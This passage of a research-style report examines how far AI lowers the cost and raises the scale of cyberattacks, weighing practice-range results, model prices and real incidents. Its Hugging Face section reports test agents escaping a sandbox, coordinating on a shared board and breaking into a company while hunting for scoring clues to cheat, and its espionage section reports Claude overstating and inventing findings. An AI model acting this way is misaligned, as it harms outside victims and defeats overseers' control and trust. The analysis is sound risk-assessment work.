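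Automation could also weaken the protection that targets get from having different vulnerabilities. Herley calculates that if viable targets fall into 20 equal groups, each vulnerable to a different attack, an attacker working for profit will reach about 2% of them, compared with 34% if one attack works on all. Preparing an attack for a small group is rarely worthwhile. If a model could adapt to whatever weakness it found, at little extra cost, an attacker could treat the 20 groups more like one large group.

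These calculations leave out changes that would hurt attackers. Other attackers can buy the same models, and Herley points out that competition for the same victims reduces each attacker's return. People may grow more suspicious as they receive more scams, and defenders can automate too. The calculations also apply the fall in cost to the whole attack, whereas AI may make the conversation cheaper but leave collecting the money as difficult as before. In a later paper, *Security, Cybercrime and Scale*, Herley argues that many technically possible attacks make no economic sense when you include the cost of finding suitable targets and turning access into money.

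### Costs beyond the model

Irregular's $224 and $965 cover the cost of running a model in a test. A real operation has other expenses. Building or adapting a scaffold is mostly a one-off cost, so it matters less as the number of successes grows. An attacker pays for infrastructure and for checking results on every attempt, including failures. After each success, there is also the cost of turning access into money. Herley notes that software rarely does this alone: criminals have stolen millions of bank passwords, but they must recruit and manage people to move the money out of the accounts.

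The total cost per paying result is roughly

F/n + (c + h)/p + m,

where F is the one-off cost, n the number of successes that share it, c the model fee per run, h the other costs per run, p the success rate and m the cost of exploiting each success.

A low success rate multiplies every cost that recurs with each run, so greater reliability saves human labour as well as computing. On Irregular's cryptography challenge, an extra $10 per run for checking would add $588 to the cost of each success, more than twice the model fees, compared with $10 if every run succeeded.

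Costs other than model fees can make up most of the cost of a success, as some invented figures show. Suppose an attacker spends $20,000 on preparation, $10 on checking each run and $500 on exploiting each success, with the same model fees and success rate as in the cryptography challenge. A single success would cost about $21,300. If 100 successes shared the preparation, each would cost about $1,500, of which only $224 would be model fees. A well-organised group that spread its preparation over many successes could therefore pay far less for each one than a beginner using the same model.

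The cost per success also depends on what counts as a success. If a break-in costs $965 and only one in 20 leads to a payment, the attacker spends $19,300 per paying victim, before any of the other costs. Similarly, someone assessing a propaganda campaign would want the cost per persuaded voter rather than per message.

### How fast the price is falling

Prices for AI are falling so fast that any dollar figure in an evaluation soon goes out of date. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess, and found that the price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna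 did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later, possibly because companies can charge extra until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates that also vary widely. In one study, the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. A second study estimates that token prices fall anywhere from 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

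None of the benchmarks that Roodman and Bye used tests hacking, so applying their rates to Irregular's results is speculative. If costs fell 13-fold in a year, the $965 success would then cost about $74. It would cost about $205 at the slower 4.7-fold rate and about $13 at the faster 75-fold rate. Nearly every attacker who could afford $74 could also afford $205.

Cheaper models do much less to reduce the other costs. In the invented example with 100 successes, a 13-fold fall in model fees would lower the cost of each success from about $1,500 to $1,300. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article made a similar point about legitimate work, predicting that the price of finished, checked work will fall much more slowly than the price of a benchmark score. Another commenter, Nils Lehr, objected that investors' money is holding prices down while AI companies make losses. If so, the figures overstate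 the technical progress, but an attacker still benefits from the subsidised price.

Even as prices fall, the newest results may still be expensive. Roodman and Bye measured the cost of a fixed level of performance, but the hardest tasks may need longer runs on more expensive models. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168. It succeeded every time, though, so its cost per success was far below the $965 per success on Irregular's easier-sounding network challenge.

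### The delay before open-weight models catch up

A developer can close a customer's account, watch for misuse or restrict a model to trusted users. These controls don't work once an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machines, and the attacker can often remove the model's built-in refusals. Defenders can therefore use the time before open-weight models match closed ones to prepare.

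In July 2026 AISI put this delay at 4–7 months for cyber capabilities, down from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025. On AISI's shorter tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier, but it was almost seven months behind on AISI's ranges. AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. It also warned that its results did not show whether open-weight models would reproduce the jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

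By October an open-weight model had nearly matched GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on cybersecurity tests. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on an Epoch AI index that combines such tests. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored 160, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. By then the best closed model had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores rest on only a few tests. The October estimate of a 6 to 7 month gap overlaps with AISI's range and comes from different tests, so it isn't evidence that the gap has started to widen again.

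The delay for AI in general can be shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December. That figure may be a poor guide to the delay in hacking ability, because Moonshot said it had deliberately reduced the model's offensive cyber abilities (AsiaOne, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). The model's predecessor, Kimi K3, was already much weaker at hacking than top American models. It scored 32.2% in the joint British and American assessment that NIST published in July, while they averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

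Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a range run of 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the two Claude Opus models. A cheap run can still fail, though, and V4-Pro made less progress on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5. A fairer comparison uses tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so that the cost of a run equals the cost of a success. On those tasks, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker whose task V4-Pro can do reliably would thus pay about 45 times as much to use Opus 4.5.

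Harder targets still cost more. In an offline test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 compromised six recent versions of Firefox with no human input, for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Irregular considers about that much affordable for attackers with limited money. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome, though they think better prompting or a stronger model might change that.

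## Does success on a practice network carry over to a defended one?

AISI measured success rates and costs on practice networks where nobody was trying to stop the model. On a live company network, security staff may notice an intruder, cut off its access and fix the weakness it used. A model that takes over a practice network cheaply and reliably could therefore do much worse on a defended one, although some features of the tests also make models look weaker than they are.

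### What the ranges leave out

When Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI wrote that its ranges lack "active defenders and defensive tooling" and that models face no penalty for setting off security alerts. All three omissions make an attack easier. Defenders can lock an intruder out halfway through. Defensive tools, such as software that blocks suspicious programs, can make a step fail even when no person is watching. A penalty for alerts would force a model to balance speed against stealth, whereas on a range it can try any approach. The lack of a penalty also makes it hard to judge how well a model could hide, because a model that set off many alerts may have had no reason to avoid them.

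The designers of The Last Ones also planted a route through it, whereas a real network is not guaranteed to have one. Zero Energy has no planted route, and AISI gave its machines automated protection, but the range still differed from most live networks. The differences below come from accounts by Zorz and from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI did not measure their effects separately, so the second column gives only the likely direction of each effect.

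| Zero Energy compared with a live network | Likely effect on the models' success rate |
|---|---|
| No security team, human or AI, to respond | Higher |
| One set of Windows protections off, because it worked badly in the simulation | Higher |
| No security updates from September 2026 or later | Higher, if a missing update would have fixed a flaw the models used |
| Router error that gave access to internal services | Higher than for an attacker starting outside |
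| No internet access | Lower, because the models could not look things up or download tools |
| No neglected old systems | Lower, because these are often weak points |
| No staff to deceive | Lower |
| Small network without cloud services | Unclear: fewer ways in, but less to search |

The missing security team could change the results a great deal. The two Astra models have the same perfect score, but Constantin reports that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. If a security team had a 5% chance each hour of detecting and removing the intruder, GPT-6.2 Astra would get through a run of median length about 45% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra about 11% of the time. With a 20% chance each hour, the figures would be about 3% and almost zero. These detection rates are invented, and a model trying to hide might work more slowly. Still, a difference in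 speed that doesn't affect scores on an undefended range could determine whether an attack succeeds on a defended one.

The next version of Zero Energy will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold. According to Thesis9, AISI wants to distinguish the ability to break in from the ability to move around once inside.

### Why a range can also understate ability

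AISI describes the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Extra effort has also helped other testers. David Slater, co-founder of the security-testing company Armadin, told Axios that his company's AI agents surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). Armadin had used additional training and human expertise, which an evaluator with a simple scaffold does not use.

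Small token budgets and weak elicitation make a score too low, while having no defenders makes it too high. Evaluators cannot assume that these errors cancel out. Extra tokens may help much less against a security team than on a practice network, because each additional attempt risks detection.

### From single tasks to whole scenarios

Early hacking benchmarks set isolated tasks, such as a staged puzzle or a flaw that the software's maker had already fixed. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* argues that these tasks are too short to show how errors build up. A model may write good code and analyse a network well, yet fail when it has to combine these skills, choose between routes or recover from its own mistakes. Irregular concludes that single-task tests "underestimate operational risk". But the failures it describes suggest the opposite, because if a model can do each part but not the whole,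 its scores on the parts overstate the threat.

CyScenarioBench distinguishes three levels of test. A task covers one skill, a path covers a sequence of steps along one branch of an attack, and a campaign covers a full attack with several possible routes. Irregular studies real incidents, maps the decisions the attackers faced and builds simulated networks around similar decisions. It keeps the scenarios private so that models cannot have learned the answers in training. The networks contain monitoring tools that react to the attacker and simulated employees who vary in how easily they are deceived. Testers record where a model loses track of the situation, takes a wrong branch or reaches a dead end.

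A run counts only if the model completes the whole scenario, so a model that scored 0% may still have completed part of it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored 0%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and its successor Mythos 5 36.7%. Epoch AI collected these figures from the developers' publications and confirmed with Irregular that they are comparable. Because the tasks differ, the similarity between Mythos Preview's score and its 3 successes in 10 on The Last Ones does not show that monitoring made no difference.

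Irregular acknowledges that no simulation fully reproduces the defences and human behaviour of a live organisation. CyScenarioBench also does not yet properly cover attacks by several AI agents working together.

To describe how hard each scenario is, and why, the company developed a scoring system, which it presents in Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*. The system gives separate scores for six abilities:

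- finding flaws in software
- building exploits
- gathering information about the target
- deceiving people
- staying hidden, which Irregular calls operational security
- planning and coordinating the whole operation

The scores describe the test, not the model. Before any model attempts a scenario, its designers divide it into steps and rate how difficult each step would be for a person, usually from 0 to 10. They rate planning once for the whole scenario and the other five abilities at every step. The score for a step is

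ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^c₅ − 4),

where c₁ to c₅ are the five ratings. Because each point on the scale stands for a large increase in difficulty, the highest rating largely determines the result. A step rated 3.0 for building an exploit and 1.9 for staying hidden scores 3.2. If a better-defended network raised the second rating to 5.0, the step would score 5.1, although the exploit itself would be no harder to build. Irregular finds that staying hidden is the ability that most often adds to the difficulty of another. A range with no defenders and no penalty for alarms would rate close to zero on it.

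The scenario score combines the steps with the same formula, then adds one fifth of the planning score. In Irregular's worked example, a published simulation of spying by the Russian group APT29, the hardest step scores 3.4 but the whole scenario scores 5.4, of which planning contributes 0.84. The need for stealth adds almost nothing to the scores of the two hardest steps, so a model could fail this scenario for reasons that have little to do with defenders. Scores for each step can show what a model was unable to do, which a single pass or fail result would hide.

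SOLVE+ leaves out general programming skill, which other benchmarks cover, and anything that requires being physically near the target. Its ratings also reflect what is hard for people, which may differ from what is hard for models.

### Finding a flaw and building an exploit

Two of the six abilities are easy to confuse. An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then build an exploit for it. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the evidence on Mythos Preview found a large advance in building exploits and a less certain advance in finding flaws.

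Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Most measure how well models build exploits, often from a description of the flaw. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months). Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models, partly because early comparisons used a weaker checkpoint of Mythos Preview and partly because both models were near the maximum score on several tests.

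Mythos Preview made big gains on ExploitGym, which disables the standard protections built into software, and on ExploitBench, which leaves them on. The advance therefore does not depend on disabling those protections. However, neither test includes a security team that could respond.

Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it looked at the number of serious flaws that 21 organisations disclosed. The total was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic had given selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the effort. Organisations that suddenly search much harder will find more flaws even with an old model, so we cannot tell how much of the rise came from the new one.

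Other evidence suggests that older models were already good at this. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. In curl, which several AI tools had reportedly scanned before, Mythos Preview found only the one low-severity flaw. The project's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was more impressed. It rated the model as highly as elite human researchers, but said it had not found entirely new types of flaw.

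A direct test would give an older and a newer model the same code and the same budget. Without such a test, Epoch AI thinks the practical gains in discovery came mostly from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. Those gains still matter because they reduce the time people need to check each report.

### Tests that include defences

A model can get better at breaking into networks without getting much better at evading their defences. In September 2026, Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on sets of individual tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94%, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. On evading defences it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model. A 52% score is not reassuring, but the one-point gain is a reason not to assume that GPT-6 Astra improved as much against defended networks as it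 did on Zero Energy, which it took over and GPT-5.6 Sol did not.

*The Offensive Frontier*, from the consulting firm Booz Allen, ranks models by what they do in a live environment. It bases scores on records of network traffic, computer logs and an intrusion detection system, rather than on a model's own account of what it achieved. Claude Mythos came first of 18 models with a score of 80, ahead of Grok-4.5 on 49 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 46, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Given a stolen employee login, Mythos gained administrator control on every attempt. It was the only model to succeed on a harder test without a login.

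The ranking depended on the software around each model. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, with 13 points, but Booz Allen then paired it with additional attack software, and the result cast doubt on the firm's own ranking. The intrusion detection system can only record and flag suspicious activity, so someone or something else has to act on the warning.

Testers can measure the effect of defenders by running the same attacker with and without them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) sets out an experiment in which an AI attacker faces either an ordinary range, which changes only in response to the attacker's actions, or one where AI defenders also act independently. The drop in the attacker's performance measures the effect of the defence. The size of that drop depends on how good the defenders are, so evaluators cannot assume the same drop on other ranges.

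AISI has also tested models on a copy of its own research platform, a cloud system it had built for work, not as a test. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which the attacker began with an ordinary researcher's access. The copy held no real data, but it had the same defences and detection systems as the original. Several models found and exploited serious weaknesses that AISI had not known about. One model used less than £150 in tokens to find a five-step route to other users' data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

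One basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain login credentials and unexpected network traffic. Whether a defender would have noticed the agent therefore depended on which product they had bought. The exercise did not test whether a security team could have stopped the agent in time or whether the agent could have broken in from outside.

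The £150 also doesn't include staff time. When models reviewed the platform's source code, they reported many flaws that turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit, and experienced engineers had to sort through them. An outside attacker without the engineers' knowledge of the platform might find this sorting harder, though they could test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it.

### How well defended are real targets?

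One reading of a success on an undefended range is that it overstates the danger, because a competent organisation has staff and tools that the range lacks. Slater took a similar view in July, before the Zero Energy results, when he told Axios that testers were "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. His company sells more realistic testing, so he has an interest in saying this, but AISI's own caveats support the point.

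The other reading is that many real organisations are no better defended than the range. Britain's NCSC has given this some support, saying in November that "none of the weaknesses being exploited" in recent AI-assisted attacks were new (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. These statements show that poorly defended targets exist, but not how common they are, because attacks succeed most often where defences are weak and the victims are therefore not a fair sample of all organisations.

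The two readings fit different attackers. Suppose a model can take over 30% of weakly defended networks but only 1% of well-defended ones, and that one network in five is weakly defended. An attacker who chose networks at random would succeed about 7% of the time. One who could recognise the weak networks in advance would succeed 30% of the time. A group set on one particular well-defended company would have a 1% chance. A success rate measured on an undefended range is therefore a reasonable estimate for the attacker who can pick weak targets, but far too high for the group with a fixed target.

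The share of weak networks can also change quickly. NCSC head Richard Horne said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Each fix protects only the organisations that install it, so an organisation that falls behind becomes an easier target even if nothing on its own network has changed.

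## What have real AI-assisted attacks shown about scale?

Attacks on real organisations involve live defences, weaknesses that nobody planned, and attackers who hope to gain something, all of which practice networks lack. The public record since late 2025 includes a campaign against badly protected firewalls, a state espionage operation, a break-in by AI models that had escaped from a test, and some data on larger groups of attackers. An attack can scale by reaching more targets, moving faster or getting deeper into each network, and AI seems to have helped in different ways in different cases.

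### More than 600 firewalls

In early 2026, one attacker or perhaps a small group got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. These devices control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, published by Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, dates the campaign from 11 January to 18 February, a rate of about 16 devices a day. Amazon describes the attacker as Russian-speaking, probably financially motivated, and of low to medium technical skill.

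The attacker looked for devices that accepted logins from the open internet and were protected only by weak passwords, and did not exploit any flaw in the firewalls. They used at least two commercial AI services to write tools, plan attacks and suggest what to do next inside a victim's network. Amazon thinks an operation of this size would previously have taken a much larger and more skilled team.

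Inside the networks of several organisations, the attacker copied complete databases of login details and targeted the backup systems, which can be preparation for locking a victim's data and demanding a ransom. Amazon reports no ransom demand. Mostly, though, the attacker failed at anything beyond the simplest automated routes. The AI's instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker could not adapt them when a network differed from the plan, or work out why an attempt had failed. In their notes, the attacker described one victim's main systems as "well-protected", and they moved on to easier targets when they met good defences.

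AI therefore seems to have increased the number of targets much more than the depth of the attacks, which is enough for an attacker who doesn't care which victims they hit. However, some of the 600 devices probably belonged to the same organisation, so there were probably fewer victims than devices. Amazon does not say how many devices the attacker tried, so we can't calculate a success rate, and there is no comparison with the same attacker working without AI. Criminals automated the search for weak passwords long before language models existed, so AI may have made more difference to later work, such as sorting stolen files, than to the number of firewalls.

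### An espionage campaign with few people

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a skilled group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means four or five, the group got into roughly one target in seven.

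Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen login details, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. If each intrusion needs ten minutes of human attention for every two hours of machine work, one person could in principle run about a dozen at once.

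The attackers lost some of the time they had saved because they had to check Claude's work. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* covers scepticism about the headline figure, citing Ars Technica and the security specialist Dan Tentler. The figure warrants caution because Anthropic inferred the AI's share from the pace, volume and pattern of its activity, and does not define a unit of tactical work. An AI that makes thousands of requests can produce most of the activity without producing most of the result, especially if some of its findings are false. Anthropic's report also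 lists no technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that outsiders could look for in their own records, whereas Amazon published two such addresses for the firewall campaign.

The potential increase in scale depends heavily on how much of the work people still do. If they do a fraction h, the same staff can handle up to 1/h times as many operations. A human share of 10% would allow ten times as many, 20% would allow five times, and 50% only twice. The possible increase therefore differs by a factor of two across Anthropic's range of 10–20%, and a sceptic's estimate could make it much smaller.

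In this case, each person could direct more work, and the work probably went faster. It is unclear whether the group got into more organisations than it would have without AI, because Anthropic does not compare the campaign with the group's earlier operations.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its models, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark for building exploits, with some safeguards off and in an environment that was meant to have no internet access. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents stuck on tasks, some of which were impossible, looked for ways to cheat. They found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet,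 and they went to Hugging Face for clues about how OpenAI scored the test.

Press counts of the incident differ, but the organisations involved have published their own. OpenAI released a technical report, and Hugging Face, the victim, gave its first account in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' records for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

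| Measure | Figure | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that used the shared message board | About 1,200 | METR |
| Agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face | About 700 | METR |
| Messages and files the agents exchanged | More than 70,000 | METR |
| Period of the main intrusion | 11–13 July | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face production servers on which agents ran code | 41 | OpenAI |
| Time from one compromised server process to administrative access across several server clusters | Under 13 hours | OpenAI |
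| Attacker actions in Hugging Face's log | More than 17,000 | Hugging Face |

METR's figures have limits. OpenAI set the dates and questions for the investigation and could remove non-public information, although METR says it noted any removal that mattered to its conclusions. There were so many records that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigation used about $400,000 in free computing credits in six days.

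The incident resolves some of the doubts about range results. Hugging Face was a working company with its own defences, nobody had laid out a route for the models, and the agents found and exploited previously unknown flaws. They also got deeper into their target's systems than the firewall campaign did, gaining full control of at least one production server and downloading four private code repositories.

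The Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence of how well defenders can stop such attacks. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI, and METR notes that the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. By then the agents had had a weekend to spread. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. But many of the agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators, had already ended by the morning of 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. The attack had therefore weakened considerably before Hugging Face cut off access, and nobody knows how it would have gone if those runs had continued.

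OpenAI was slower. Its monitoring had picked up related activity on 27 June, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The company didn't connect its models to the break-in until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public.

### Why sharing changes the arithmetic

Range tests usually run each agent separately, and the standard pass@k calculation treats those runs as independent, but at Hugging Face the agents shared what they found. One agent found working login credentials and posted them for the rest. The next day, the same agent discovered how to make a Hugging Face server reveal private data. After a second agent reproduced the method and posted it, hundreds of agents turned to the attack.

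An invented example shows how much sharing solutions can matter. Suppose an attack has five steps and each agent has a 10% chance of solving any one of them. An agent working alone would complete all five once in 100,000 attempts, and the chance that at least one of 50 separate agents finishes is about 0.05%. If the 50 agents share every solution, each step needs only one agent to solve it, and the chance of completing all five is about 97%. The example exaggerates the benefit because it assumes that the agents' failures are independent and that sharing works perfectly.

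The real agents also got in one another's way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one complaining that others had ignored its requests to pause and were blocking its work. METR still concludes that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. Some agents, to help the others, ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test. Testing agents one at a time would miss the gains from working together.

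### How it differed from a criminal campaign

The agents were looking for clues about a test, not money, and the attack did not improve their scores. According to OpenAI, most already had the answers they needed but had wrongly inferred that the scoring software would also check how they obtained them. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with public models. A criminal with the same access might have done much more damage, for example by demanding a ransom or altering files that other companies download.

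A criminal also could not have bought the research model, and OpenAI gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its products allow. The agents did not pay for computing, so the incident provides no cost per success to compare with a criminal's budget. They also focused more on fooling an automated scorer than on hiding from people, whereas a criminal has to worry about the police.

OpenAI adds that a model's tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the software and instructions of its commercial product. This measures how often a model attacks outside systems without being asked, so it does not show how well the product would resist a customer who wanted to attack someone.

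The incident is evidence that AI agents can penetrate a real company's systems quickly and deeply, but it is much weaker evidence about how many companies they could attack. Hugging Face was the main outside victim, though the agents also used an account on another company's storage service and broke into a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. OpenAI mentions other attempts that failed.

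### What banned accounts reveal

These three cases became public because they were unusual. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) looks at misuse more broadly. It analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and compares each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Some of the results also appear in the annual data-breach report of Verizon, the American telecoms company.

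Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used Claude to prepare for attacks by developing malicious software, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a network they had broken into. This suggests that most attackers still carried out the attack itself without AI, or never got that far. But Anthropic may have banned some accounts while they were still preparing, and any AI they used elsewhere afterwards would be missing from the data.

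Guru and colleagues gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months of the year to 56% in the last six. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample may over-represent longer and more active operations.

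The researchers add the three parts of the score rather than multiplying them, so that someone who builds working malware but has no known victim still gets a substantial score. This makes sense for deciding which users to investigate first, but it means the rise from 33% to 56% describes how worrying the accounts looked, not how many organisations they harmed.

Using many techniques also no longer distinguishes dangerous attackers. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The Chinese espionage group used 30, no more than some low-risk accounts, yet it received the maximum risk score of 100. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the group's scaffold, which let the AI carry out one stage after another with little human help.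 If they are right, the ability to combine skills into a working operation is still rare, even though a broad set of skills is now easy to acquire.

### The PHP flaws

A single flaw in widely used software can expose far more organisations than any of these campaigns reached. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, known together as PHP2Shell. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). AI is therefore known to have helped find the flaws, but it is unclear how much the attackers used it.

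*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts came on 17 October, four days before the fixes, and that mass activity began shortly after the fixes were released. Yet SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* says there were still no reports of mass exploitation by 26 October. Attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. The two accounts are compatible if most of the early activity was scanning and failed attempts.

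Later information makes the picture somewhat worse. OffSeq, a threat-information service, lists confirmed attacks on real systems, including devices from the security company Palo Alto Networks, and says millions of servers remained vulnerable despite the fixes. This is evidence of real victims, but not of compromise on the scale many had feared. On 23 November, Arghire (2026) described in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* another flaw that reopened the same line of attack, so the October fixes had not ended the danger.

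The gap between exposed servers and known victims has several possible explanations. The most attractive targets may have been patched in time, the flaws may have been hard to exploit on ordinary websites, or attackers may have got in unnoticed. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes worldwide patching, which supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the others.

Defensive measures also caused disruption. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that word of the flaws leaked early and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. A count of hacked servers would not include this disruption.

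### What the record leaves out

The public learned about these cases in very different ways, and the way each came to light affects what anyone could count.

| Case | How investigators learned of the AI's role | What they could not count |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall campaign | The attacker left plans and tools on an open server | Devices tried, money lost |
| Espionage campaign | Anthropic saw the activity on its own service | Any use of other companies' models |
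| Hugging Face | The victim recognised an AI agent, and OpenAI later identified its own models | What the same agents could do to other companies |
| 832 accounts | Anthropic monitored its own users | Completed attacks, victims |
| PHP flaws | Researchers disclosed how they found the flaws, but the attackers' use of AI is unclear | Compromised servers that nobody has noticed |

Victims usually see the effects of an attack but not the tools behind it. Hugging Face recognised from the pattern of activity that an AI agent was at work, but could not tell which model it was. AWS learned so much about the firewall attacker because the attacker had protected their own files badly. A more careful attacker might have looked like any other criminal. AI developers also cannot see what attackers do with open-weight models. The best-documented attackers may therefore be the careless ones and those who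 used a closely monitored service, which makes the documented cases a poor guide to how many attacks involve AI.

The companies that hold the evidence also decide what to release. Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest in showing that they catch misuse, and Amazon sells security products. Many victims would rather not disclose that they were attacked. A rise in published cases could therefore reflect more attacks, better detection or a greater willingness to publish.

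Even a complete list of attacks would not measure harm. The 17,000 actions in Hugging Face's log were all part of one intrusion, and one stolen database can do more damage than hundreds of firewall logins that give attackers no further access. To compare the harm, investigators would need to know how many organisations lost data or money, how long their services were down and how much recovery cost. They would also need similar figures for attacks without AI, since a criminal using only a list of common passwords might have breached some of the same victims.

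## What lies between a correct biology answer and a working weapon?

Nobody can safely rehearse a whole biological attack the way AISI can stage a whole attack on a simulated network, so evaluators test parts of the process. Knowledge is the easiest part to test because asking a model questions requires no laboratory work. How much a high-scoring model adds to the danger depends on what else an attacker would need.

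### The stages of a biological attack

Someone who wants to cause mass harm with a pathogen has to plan the attack, obtain materials, do the laboratory work, produce enough of the agent and release it effectively. The attack causes no harm unless that last stage works too. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) calls this sequence the biorisk chain and points out that access to information usually matters at an early stage.

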